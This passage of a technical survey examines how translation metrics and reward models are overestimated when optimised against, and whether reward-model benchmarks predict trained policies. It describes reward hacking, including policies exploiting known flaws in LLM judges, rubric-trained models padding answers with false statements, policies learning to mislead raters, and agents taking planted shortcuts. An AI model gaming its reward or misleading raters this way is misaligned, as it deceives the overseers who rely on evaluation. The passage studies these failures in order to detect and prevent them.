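The totals show the same pattern. MBR with MetricX reduced the penalty for style, terminology and similar errors from 0.43 to 0.30, but raised the penalty for inaccuracy from 0.80 to 0.98. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that this trade-off explains why their results differ from earlier ones, in which raters liked MBR output. Older systems had more to gain in fluency and style. Gemini was already fluent, and raters gave its greedy translations a lower average penalty than the professional references (1.52 against 1.80), so its gains were too small to offset the losses in accuracy.

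The study covers one translation model, and each translation had only one rater. The overestimate is too large for rater noise to explain easily, but its size could differ with a different model or number of samples.

### Which ensembles helped

Kovacs and colleagues also selected translations with several metrics at once. In the simplest version, each metric ranks the 128 samples and the program picks the sample with the best average rank. The most successful ensemble combined learned metrics such as MetricX, COMET-22 and BLEURT with measures of surface overlap such as chrF and BLEU. Its translations had an average penalty of 1.27, significantly better than greedy decoding.

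The ensemble that filtered with MetricX-QE and then applied MetricX showed no comparable improvement. Its penalty of 1.53 was practically the same as that of greedy decoding, and its accuracy penalty of 0.95 was close to that of MetricX alone.

The normal model gives a reason to expect this. If a developer averages *k* metrics whose errors each have variance *s*² and correlate with one another at ρ, the variance of the average error is

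$$s^2 \, \frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}$$

When *s*² is 1, half of any gain on a single metric is real. Averaging five metrics with independent errors raises the real share to 83%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the real share rises only to 56%.

The improvement did not depend on surface measures. Another ensemble kept the 32 samples that its QE metrics scored highest, then applied MBR decoding with learned and embedding-based metrics. Raters gave it the same penalty, 1.27. Its chrF score was 55.1, two points below greedy decoding, so a developer who used chrF as the check would have rejected a real improvement.

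Selecting translations with an ensemble also leaves fewer metrics for the final check. The most successful ensemble included MetricX, COMET-22 and chrF, so their scores for the translations it chose were no longer independent. xCOMET-XXL was not part of the ensemble, but it scored those translations slightly lower than the ones chosen by MetricX alone, even though raters preferred the ensemble's choices.

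### Interference through training data

Filtering training data with a metric optimizes that metric less directly than decoding with it, but it can still bias a comparison. Pombal and colleagues fine-tuned four copies of a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, each on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million. They chose one set at random and the other three by taking the examples that CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX scored highest. The table gives the English–Chinese results under the QE version of each metric.

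| Training data chosen by | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 |
| CometKiwi | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 |
| xCOMET | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 |

Each of the three metrics gives its best score to the model trained on data that metric selected. All three also rank filtering above random sampling, as do most of the other metrics in the experiment. The table is therefore reasonable evidence for filtering, but it cannot show which filter is best. Human ratings could, but Pombal and colleagues did not collect any for these models.

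Decoding produced sharper disagreements between metrics. For English–Chinese, MBR decoding with COMET raised the COMET score of Tower-v2-7B, a translation model, from 87.22 to 88.38. According to an earlier study relating score differences to human preferences, a gain that large would mean people favoured the new system more than 90% of the time. But its BLEURT score fell from 72.89 to 72.55 and its chrF score from 43.23 to 39.75. The study's conversion from score gains to preferences assumes that the metric hasn't been optimized, so it doesn't apply here.

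LLM judges had the same weakness. Selecting Chinese–English translations with the open judge Prometheus 2 raised their average Prometheus 2 score from 3.54 to 4.06. Scores from another judge, InstructScore, also improved slightly, but COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78. A developer who checked one judge against the other would have seen both scores improve, but the experiment does not establish that the translations were better.

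### Distortion in individual scores

System averages don't show which translations are responsible, so Pombal and colleagues looked at how COMET and chrF changed for each translation after an ordinary improvement and after optimization. The ordinary improvement was replacing the 7-billion-parameter Tower model with a 70-billion-parameter one, using greedy decoding for both. After this change, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of the translations.

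With MBR decoding on the smaller model, the share fell to about 63%, and for roughly a third of the translations COMET rose while chrF fell. Where chrF did not change, COMET still rose by almost two points on average. MBR decoding with BLEURT produced a similar but weaker shift in COMET, even though COMET was not used to select translations. COMET and BLEURT scores for individual translations correlate at 0.75.

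The disagreement alone does not prove that COMET is wrong, because chrF tends to penalize good translations that use unusual wording. Human scores provide a better comparison. Pombal and colleagues used English–Chinese data from WMT 2024 to compare GPT-4 with a larger Tower system that had used COMET for decoding, measuring both against the same four other systems. COMET again overestimated the Tower system's gains relative to the human scores.

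### Correcting the optimized score

If optimization breaks the usual relation between metrics, a program can learn that relation from unoptimized translations and use it to estimate what the score should have been. This is the idea behind MintAdjust, the correction that Pombal and colleagues propose. It takes three steps:

1. Collect translations from a system that did not use the metric, and score them with the optimized metric and several others.
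2. Train a regression model to predict the optimized metric's score for each translation from the other scores. The group used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees.
3. Score the new system's translations with the other metrics, and replace the optimized metric's score with the prediction.

Suppose COMET gives a translation 90, but usually gives about 86 to ordinary translations with the same chrF, MetricX, xCOMET and CometKiwi scores. The corrected score would be about 86, and calculating it requires no human ratings.

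The group tested the method on 11 language pairs from WMT 2024, using pairs of systems that included the one decoded with COMET. System-level soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) was 0.8277 for uncorrected COMET and 0.8278 after correction. For comparisons with three of the strongest systems, the correction raised SPA from 0.6775 to 0.6846. Replacing COMET with MetricX or xCOMET would not have helped either, since they reached only 0.8219 and 0.8199 on all the system pairs.

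The small average change combines gains and losses. SPA rose from 0.548 to 0.602 for English–Japanese but fell from 0.814 to 0.715 for English–Ukrainian. A version that learned from many systems, and only from reference-based metrics, reached 0.8656 across all language pairs. Pombal and colleagues found that combination by trying several on the same test data, so the benefit might be smaller on new data.

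The method also cannot remove an error that all its inputs share. If the other metrics overrate the same invented phrase, the regression will predict a high score for it. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs are biased too, and rely on those biases being weaker and partly different.

### Metric-tuned systems at WMT25

The 2025 WMT competition provided a larger test, because many teams had used metrics in training or decoding. For most languages, the organisers' provisional ranking, AutoRank, averaged scores from two LLM judges (GPT-4.1 and Command A) and three learned metrics (xCOMET-XL, MetricX-24 and CometKiwi-XL). Averaging was meant to limit any one metric's influence, but *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* warns that learned metrics often agree with each other and that teams may have optimized against LLM judges as well.

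Shy-hunyuan-MT, a seven-billion-parameter system, came first on AutoRank in every human-evaluated language pair except English–Bhojpuri. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, with xCOMET-XXL and an LLM judge as the reward. Human raters scored Gemini 2.5 Pro above it in 14 of the 16 pairs. The table compares the two systems in some of these pairs. On AutoRank, 1 is the best score and higher numbers are worse. The human ranks include the reference translation and are given as ranges where the ratings could not separate neighbouring systems.

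| Language pair | Shy-hunyuan-MT, AutoRank | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human rank | Gemini 2.5 Pro, AutoRank | Gemini 2.5 Pro, human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Japanese | 1.0 | 8–12 | 2.5 | 2–4 |
| English–Estonian | 1.0 | 5–6 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Czech–German | 1.0 | 4–7 | 2.5 | 1 |
| English–Czech | 1.0 | 2 | 3.4 | 1 |
| English–Chinese | 1.0 | 2–4 | 4.0 | 6–11 |

The automatic ranking overstated how good Shy-hunyuan-MT was, but the system was still strong. Kocmi and colleagues report that it was the best of the smaller open systems in 10 language pairs. Training on metrics may well have improved it, but we can't tell from these rankings because raters did not compare it with a version trained without metrics.

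Two entries based on Command A come closer to such a comparison. A team entered a version tuned for translation, with preference optimization and MBR decoding, and the organisers entered the ordinary model. Both reached human evaluation in eight language pairs. The tuned version had the better AutoRank in all eight and the better human score in six. In Czech–German, its AutoRank was better (2.1 against 4.8) but its human score was slightly lower (85.6 against 86.8). The other exception was Egyptian Arabic, where its human score was 34.6 and the ordinary model's was 74.0. Many systems wrote the wrong variety of Arabic there, so that gap is poor evidence about metric tuning in general.

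The separate scores behind AutoRank show how a majority of related metrics can outweigh better evidence. These are the results for four systems in English–Czech:

| System | CometKiwi-XL | xCOMET-XL | MetricX-24 | GPT-4.1 judge | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.633 | 0.574 | −6.2 | 91.5 | 88.7 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 0.639 | −5.5 | 89.4 | 87.1 |
| Claude 4 | 0.606 | 0.522 | −7.9 | 83.0 | 79.6 |
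| Laniqo | 0.643 | 0.608 | −6.5 | 69.9 | 66.1 |

Laniqo's developers had used MBR decoding and a QE metric. All three trained metrics scored its translations above Claude 4's, while the GPT-4.1 judge scored them far below, and the raters agreed with the judge. Averaging left the two systems almost level in AutoRank, at 8.8 for Laniqo and 9.0 for Claude 4. The judge ranked all four systems in the same order as the raters, although Shy-hunyuan-MT had been trained against a judge running on a different model.

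To estimate how much metric-tuned systems had affected the tests of the evaluators, Lavie and colleagues recalculated each evaluator's SPA using only translation systems unlikely to have been tuned on metrics, mainly general-purpose LLMs and public translation services.

| Evaluator | SPA, all systems | SPA, systems unlikely to be tuned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
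| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| Sentinel-cand | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| CometKiwi | 0.526 | 0.551 |

Removing the other systems halved GPT-4.1's lead over COMET-22, from 0.140 to 0.070. The smaller set was not simply easier to rank, since chrF barely changed. But it did differ in other ways, and the Command R7B judge fell by 0.090, so a change of 0.06 in one evaluator would be weak evidence by itself. The COMET variants rose together, which is stronger evidence.

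Sentinel-cand had the largest rise, although its only input is the translation and developers had little reason to optimize against it. Like COMET-22, it is built on XLM-RoBERTa and was trained on WMT ratings. The most likely explanation is that tuning on other metrics had increased stylistic features that sentinel-cand also scores highly. If so, a metric can become unreliable even when no one has optimized against it.

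The organisers also used AutoRank to choose which systems people would rate. They could afford human ratings for about 18 systems per language pair, and the rest kept their automatic rank as the official result. If a metric-tuned system displaced a better one, the human evaluation could not correct the mistake. For the next round, Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would evaluate every system.

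## Whether reward-model tests predict the trained model

The most direct way to judge a reward model is to train a policy on it and have people rate the policy's outputs. Doing this for every candidate would take too long, so developers usually choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark. The score is useful only if higher-scoring reward models also produce better policies.

### Accuracy at picking the better response

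Most reward-model benchmarks measure accuracy. Each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and the reward model is right if it scores the better response higher. Random guessing would be right half the time. The most widely used benchmark of this kind is RewardBench, which Nathan Lambert and colleagues released in 2024.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by setting one good response against three bad ones, so guessing is right only 25% of the time. Most of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions people had typed to chatbots. Some prompts include an exact instruction, such as to answer without the letter "u". Others have several equally good answers. If the prompt is to name a colour of the rainbow, every real colour should score above every wrong answer, and the gap between red and green should be small. The best reward model was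 right 84.1% of the time overall, but only 66.3% on exact instructions.

Gehrmann argues from citation data that research on metrics and research on reward models have developed separately. Gehrmann took up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts of the works they cited for words such as "metric" and "reward". Fewer than 10% of citations went from one field to the other, while almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to other work on rewards and reinforcement learning. Counting keywords is crude, but the pattern was stable from year to year.

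To show the downside of the separation, Gehrmann ran CometKiwi on a translation test that other researchers had built for reward models. Those researchers had tested large language models on it but no translation metrics. The table shows accuracy on the harder half of the test, where human raters gave the two translations similar scores.

| Evaluator | German–English | English–German | Chinese–English | English–Chinese |
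|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 61% | 77% | 80% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62% | 69% | 76% | 79% |
| CometKiwi (2022) | 59% | 68% | 59% | 86% |

CometKiwi, which has only 550 million parameters, beat GPT-4o on translations out of English but lost by 12 and 18 points on translations into English. A second experiment tested judgments of whether a source article supports a summary. A metric trained for that task had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments, while no general language model exceeded 0.50.

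Small specialized metrics are therefore worth including in such comparisons. But 86% accuracy for English–Chinese does not make CometKiwi a safe reward for translation into Chinese, because Knowles and colleagues found signs that it scores entirely English output higher than output that mixes English and Chinese.

### Nine reward models and the policies they trained

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, compared reward models' benchmark scores with the results of training on them. They chose nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench and used each to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with direct preference optimization. The original Llama model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them all. The highest-scoring response to each prompt became the preferred response in a training pair, and one drawn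 at random from the ranking became the rejected response.

For six days in September 2024, the group ran the policies on Chatbot Arena, where users voted without knowing which model wrote which answer. Their 12,190 votes gave each policy an Arena score. The table shows this score next to the reward model's accuracy at telling correct answers from incorrect ones in five subjects, including maths and coding.

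| Reward model | Accuracy on correct answers | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.69 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 0.62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.60 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.61 | 1189 |
| *None (starting model)* | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.56 | 1173 |
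| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 0.63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 0.61 | 1172 |

The best policy gained 38 points over the starting model, which corresponds to winning about 55% of votes. Four of the nine reward models produced policies that scored below the starting model, though the differences were within the statistical error. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy.

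Frick and colleagues then looked for measures that would have predicted the Arena scores. The best was plain accuracy on 16,038 earlier Arena votes. They also had each reward model rank 20 chat models from best to worst, but how closely that ranking matched the human one barely predicted the Arena scores. As with translation metrics, ranking whole systems well was not evidence that a reward model could judge single outputs well, which preference optimization requires.

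The original RewardBench score correlated negatively with the result. One reason may be that Frick and colleagues picked reward models from near the top of RewardBench, where differences in score mean little. Another possible reason is that developers tuned their reward models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues suspect this because scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for those they had trained.

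A reward model's scores in its weakest categories also predicted the Arena scores better than its average score did. Frick and colleagues split the Arena votes into categories such as coding, maths and hard prompts, and put the scores in each category on a common scale. For nearly every measure, the correlation with the Arena scores rose as they gave more weight to the weakest categories. For accuracy, the correlation peaked at 0.80.

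Suppose one reward model is right 68% of the time in each of six categories, while another is right 76% of the time in five of them and 40% in maths. The second has the higher average, 70%, but in maths it picks the worse response more often than the better one, so training on its choices would make the policy worse at maths. Frick and colleagues suggest that training can exploit a reward model's weakness in any domain.

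Nine reward models are very few for conclusions like these. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the Arena scores, but with nine points the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared dozens of measures, so the best one will look good partly by luck. In the table above, the correlation between the two columns is about 0.60, but it drops to 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B.

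The votes in the benchmark and on the trained policies came from the same website, so accuracy may have partly predicted the taste of that site's users. When the group corrected the Arena scores for style, accuracy on human votes became slightly less predictive, while accuracy on correct answers stayed as predictive as before.

### Best-of-*n* is easier to predict than reinforcement learning

Simulated preferences allow many more comparisons. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen and colleagues used ten reward models to form 90 pairings of a gold standard with an evaluator. For each pairing, they measured the policy's gain from optimizing the evaluator as a share of the gain from optimizing the gold standard directly. The rank correlation between the evaluator's accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-*n* and 0.61 for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning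 algorithm. But evaluators with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

The choice of test items made some difference. The most predictive items for best-of-*n* paired a middling response with a poor one, while those for PPO paired a very good response with a middling one, probably because PPO moves the policy further, into a range where most responses are good. Comparing five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to as much as 0.69 for PPO. For a fixed labelling budget, however, the extra responses helped only with best-of-*n*.

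RewardBench 2 showed a wider gap between the two methods. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that had not yet undergone preference training. The benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the average result on seven tasks, including maths, coding and factual questions. This is strong evidence that the benchmark predicts best-of-*n* performance, at least with this policy.

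Malik and colleagues then trained the same policy by PPO with 17 of the reward models. Poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. These policies matched a version trained by direct preference optimization, which averaged 60.3 on nine tasks, up from 54.1 before training. The researchers reported the best checkpoint from each run, so a reward model that ruined the policy later in training could still look fine.

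Some of the highest-scoring reward models did worse than this plateau. They were built on Llama Instruct, while the policy came from the Tulu line, and several of them barely improved the policy. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap. Results were also worse when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Scores on other benchmarks did not predict these failures either. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the reward model.

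### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Part of the difference arises because best-of-*n* uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. If the scores are nearly identical, the policy has very little to learn from, even when their order is entirely correct.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, express this through reward variance, which is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to one prompt. They prove that the time needed for any given improvement grows at least in proportion to

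$$\left(\text{average reward variance}\right)^{-1/3}$$

so a reward model with a thousandth of the variance raises this minimum time tenfold.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to give any of three responses, whose true qualities are 100, 20 and 10. Reward model A scores them 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, which is the right order. Reward model B scores them 1.0, 0.0 and 0.1, which swaps the two poor ones. In the simplest kind of training, each response *y* has an adjustable number θ, its probability π(*y*) is proportional to *e* to the power θ, and one update is

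$$\theta_y \leftarrow \theta_y + \eta\, \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where *r̄* is the policy's average score and η is the step size. With η = 3, one update gives these results.

| | Before training | After one update with A | After one update with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | – | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | – | 0.00007 | 0.20 |
| Probability of the best response | 33.3% | 33.7% | 56.4% |
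| Average true quality | 43.3 | 43.6 | 62.8 |

With a step size a hundred times larger, A would do as well as B on this prompt. But a developer uses one step size for all prompts, and a reward model may give responses very different scores on some prompts and nearly identical scores on others. Dividing each score by the spread within its group, as Liu and colleagues did in their MetricX run, should remove much of the slowdown, though it also magnifies trivial differences.

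Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using the reward model ArmoRM as the gold standard. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of responses from the policy and from other models. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the gold scores without changing their order, and put all the scores on a common scale.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
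|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold scores with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model with small gaps between its scores improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the imperfect reward models improved the policy more than training on the gold scores. After one epoch, the policy's true gain had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was 0.94.

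These correlations come from six reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but slow to train with, so the negative figure should not be taken as typical. They note that the relation depends on which reward models are included. Higher variance also only speeds up training, whether or not the reward favours better outputs. In a second experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and its own score rose the most during training, but it was inaccurate and did not produce the best policies. No single reward model was best for all the policies. With longer training, the true quality achieved with imperfect reward models levelled off earlier and sometimes fell.

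The table also provides evidence about whose responses a test should use. Of the five reward models, the one trained only on other models' responses did best on such responses and worst on the policy's own. Reward models with this profile tended to be poor for training and easy to exploit. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's own responses. The two results are compatible if Wen and colleagues' reward models differed mainly in how many training labels were wrong, since wrong labels would reduce accuracy on any responses. Developers choosing among reward models from different sources are closer to the situation that Razin and colleagues studied.

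### Errors that do no harm

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) extend this work in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* by asking which wrong scores matter. A wrong score below the policy's average score usually does little damage, because training makes responses with such scores less likely anyway.

Some scoring errors help training. Suppose the best response deserves 1, a mediocre one deserves 0.8 and all others deserve −1, and the policy writes the mediocre response far more often than the best one. If trained on the correct scores, the policy first learns to favor the mediocre response and can stall there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy learns the best response without that delay. Something similar happened when the group trained a small model to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier at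 the start, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one, whereas giving credit only for satisfying both could teach it both.

The paper also proves that errors on improbable responses have a negligible effect, but only if those responses are rare enough at the start of training. The maximum initial probability that the proof allows shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so the proof gives little assurance for long runs, where He and colleagues saw failures with COMET-QE.

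Shang and colleagues used this theory to derive a more lenient accuracy measure, which does not count a wrong ordering as an error if the worse response still scores below the policy's average. They trained four policies of one to three billion parameters with 13 reward models each, again with ArmoRM as the gold standard. The new measure usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation stayed below 0.4, and in some settings the correlations were negative. The trends were similar when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts.

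Accuracy predicts the trained model's performance better in some other settings. *RoboReward* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of simulated robots trained on it. It measured accuracy by how close the scores were to the simulator's true reward, so larger errors counted more. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models for chat assistants can follow individual users' preferences. It reports that its scores track best-of-*n* and PPO results much better than other benchmarks' scores do.

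### The right choice for the wrong reason

Some newer reward models write out their reasoning before they choose, so developers can check the reasoning as well as the choice. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on three benchmarks. They used each model to train an eight-billion-parameter policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

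Lai and colleagues then had Gemini 3 Pro compare each reward model's reasons with reference reasons. In one example, a user has frozen during a presentation. One reply is better because it is sympathetic, but the reward model prefers it for its bullet points. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices rested on unsound reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. A policy trained on such choices could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

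If a reward model's choice counts as correct only when its reasons are also sound, the share of correct choices correlates with the trained policies' results at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. This difference comes largely from RRM-32B, whose trained policy collapsed. The published results for the other six reward models give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure and 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy. Predicting a collapse is valuable because it is what a developer most needs to avoid, but a single case can't establish how reliably unsound reasons predict one.

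Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found the same problem by comparing reward models' reasons with human-written ones. Typically, 20% to 30% of the models' correct choices came with flawed criticism of the responses. The same models very rarely reached a correct answer to a maths problem through faulty reasoning. When choosing between only two responses, a reward model can easily be right by luck or through a superficial cue.

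The exact share depends on how one judges the reasons. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues put it at 26% and Lai and colleagues at 12%.

### Rubrics and LLM judges as rewards

Developers also try to make an LLM judge more reliable by giving it a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets:

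$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where *s*ₖ is 1 if the response meets criterion *k* and 0 otherwise, and *w*ₖ is the weight of that criterion. The obvious test is whether the judge marks the criteria correctly. Several studies from 2026 show that a judge can pass it and still be a poor reward.

Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, each for a point that a good answer should cover. A grader that marks every criterion correctly will give 0.6 to a short, accurate answer that covers six points and 0.8 to a rambling one that covers eight but adds three false statements. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found this pattern after training. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they applied the rubric, but judges of the same class preferred the original model when they compared the answers as a whole. The rubric had rewarded completeness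 more directly than it penalized wordiness, irrelevance and factual errors.

Whether training on rubrics makes answers worse depends on the subject. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained policies on rubrics in four areas, then had judges from two model families compare the trained and untrained models' answers without a rubric. In medical consultations, the trained model's rubric score rose and its answers were four times as long, but one judge preferred the untrained model in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all of them. Both judges preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing, and they disagreed in science. A judge from the same family as the training judge also found a decline in the medical answers, but a smaller one.

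*Rubric Dropout* (2026) has the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses every 20 training steps. A growing gap between their scores is the warning sign. If one judge always scores higher by the same amount, the gap stays constant and raises no false alarm. The gap would not reveal a bias that both judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

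Overoptimization has also occurred with judges that don't use rubrics. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with ordinary LLM judges scored higher and higher with those judges while their scores from a gold-standard judge began to fall. Judges that reasoned at length before scoring gave substantially different results in the same experiments.

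Training with a rubric can also improve answers as graded by judges that don't use the rubric. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) trained a model to retrieve documents for answering questions, with and without a rubric distilled from experts' knowledge. Two judges graded the answers against a reference answer without seeing the rubric. Training with the rubric raised average quality from 0.743 to 0.755 when the model retrieved three documents and from 0.753 to 0.762 when it retrieved ten. The gains are small, but both judges ranked every rubric-trained run above the run without a rubric, and the reference answer made it harder for the model to earn a high grade just by sounding thorough.

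## What evidence to require before alignment training

A reward model's benchmark score alone does not justify a training run, because it predicts the trained policy's quality too loosely. The table sets out a stricter standard of five tests, each addressing one question. The standard combines evidence from the preceding sections, but it is not an established procedure, and nobody has tried it as a whole.

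| Test | Question | What passing justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement within the policy's own candidates | Can the evaluator tell which of several outputs for one prompt is better? | Choosing among a few samples |
| Results in the worst category | Is there a kind of prompt on which it often prefers the worse output? | Using it on the categories that passed |
| Challenge sets | Does it penalize known errors heavily enough? | Going on to a trial run |
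| Trial optimization at the intended strength | What errors appear when a policy learns to score highly? | The full run, with the same policy, prompts and settings |
| Blind human ratings of the optimized outputs | Are the outputs better, and how often do they fail? | Using the trained policy on similar prompts |

### What each test adds

To test whether the evaluator agrees with people when comparing the policy's outputs for the same prompt, a developer could sample four outputs for each of 200 prompts, have three people score every output, and compare their average scores with the evaluator's. Best-of-*n* doesn't require a very high correlation. If errors were normally distributed, an evaluator with a correlation of only 0.4 on such samples would raise quality by 0.57 standard deviations when it chose the best of eight. Choosing from eight samples is also fairly safe, because a flaw that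 appears in one of every 10,000 outputs could reach at most 0.08% of prompts. Reinforcement learning is riskier because it can make a rare flaw common.

The same ratings can be split by category, but small categories are noisy. Suppose an evaluator is right 70% of the time in each of six categories, and the developer tests it on 100 pairs from each. Its measured accuracy in the worst category will average about 64%, just by chance. A developer should therefore retest the lowest category on new prompts before drawing conclusions. If the evaluator fails there again, those prompts need a different reward. Leaving them out of training is only a partial solution, because habits that the policy learns on other prompts can carry over to them.

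A challenge set measures how often an evaluator accepts a known error, but the risk also depends on how often the policy makes that error. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiplied these two rates in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* to predict which flaw in an LLM judge a policy would exploit first. Suppose each training step has 256 responses. If 4% of them contain flaw A and the judge accepts it 25% of the time, about 2.6 responses per step receive an undeserved reward. If 0.3% contain flaw B and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, only about 0.7 do. The policy should therefore exploit A first, even though the judge is much more likely to accept a response that contains B.

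Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on maths problems, using seven judges. The policy learned to exploit a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first flaw it exploited had the highest product of the two rates, but in only six did that flaw also have the highest acceptance rate. A judge's accuracy was a poor guide to its safety. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate of two related judges (97.9% against 93.3%) in all three runs, but exploited the less accurate judge in only one run.

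The method covers only flaws that the developer already knows about. Most of the flaws were common in these experiments only because Lyu and colleagues had added examples of them to the policy's earlier training. Without those examples, the policy exploited nothing in 300 steps. The prediction also applies only to the first flaw the policy exploits. In some runs, the policy later switched to another flaw that the judge accepted more often.

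The policy exploited flaws only on hard problems, where a trick that the evaluator accepted was often the only response in its group to earn a reward. A trial optimization on easy prompts could therefore miss this behavior. The trial should use the real policy and at least as many steps as the real run. It could need as much computation as the real run, but the developer can stop it as soon as a serious flaw appears and can discard the policy before anyone relies on it. Best-of-*n* with a large *n* needs less computation and can be run first.

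In the final test, people compare outputs from the trained and starting policies without knowing which is which. They should have more time or better information than the people whose ratings trained the evaluator, because the policy can learn during training to mislead raters who have only the original time and information.

Agreement between two LLM judges can't replace checking them against human labels. *BAITBENCH* (2026) used two judges to decide whether AI agents had taken planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. The judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, but on 25 runs that people also labeled, each judge matched the human label only 19 times. Those 25 runs were a small, targeted audit, so they don't show the judges' general accuracy. In Gehrmann's experiment on whether an article supports a summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same answer 89% of the time, but no general language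 model matched the human labels more than 74% of the time.

### How many outputs to rate

Suppose people check 300 randomly chosen outputs from the optimized policy and find no failures. If the true failure rate were *p*, the probability of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The largest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

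If people check 300 outputs and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. When there are no failures, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of outputs checked, so lowering it to 0.1% would require checking about 3,000 outputs without finding a failure. One failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

This result holds only for the policy and the amount of optimization that produced the outputs, and only for prompts drawn the same way. It also does not hold for each category separately. If the 300 outputs are spread evenly over six categories, each has only 50, and the limit for each is about 6%.

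The calculation assumes that raters notice every failure. If they notice only a share *d*, the correct limit is the calculated one divided by *d*. In one of the reading experiments by Wen and colleagues, people accepted 70% of the trained model's wrong answers on the problems used for comparison. If raters caught only the other 30%, zero reported failures in 300 would show only that the true rate is below about 3.3%.

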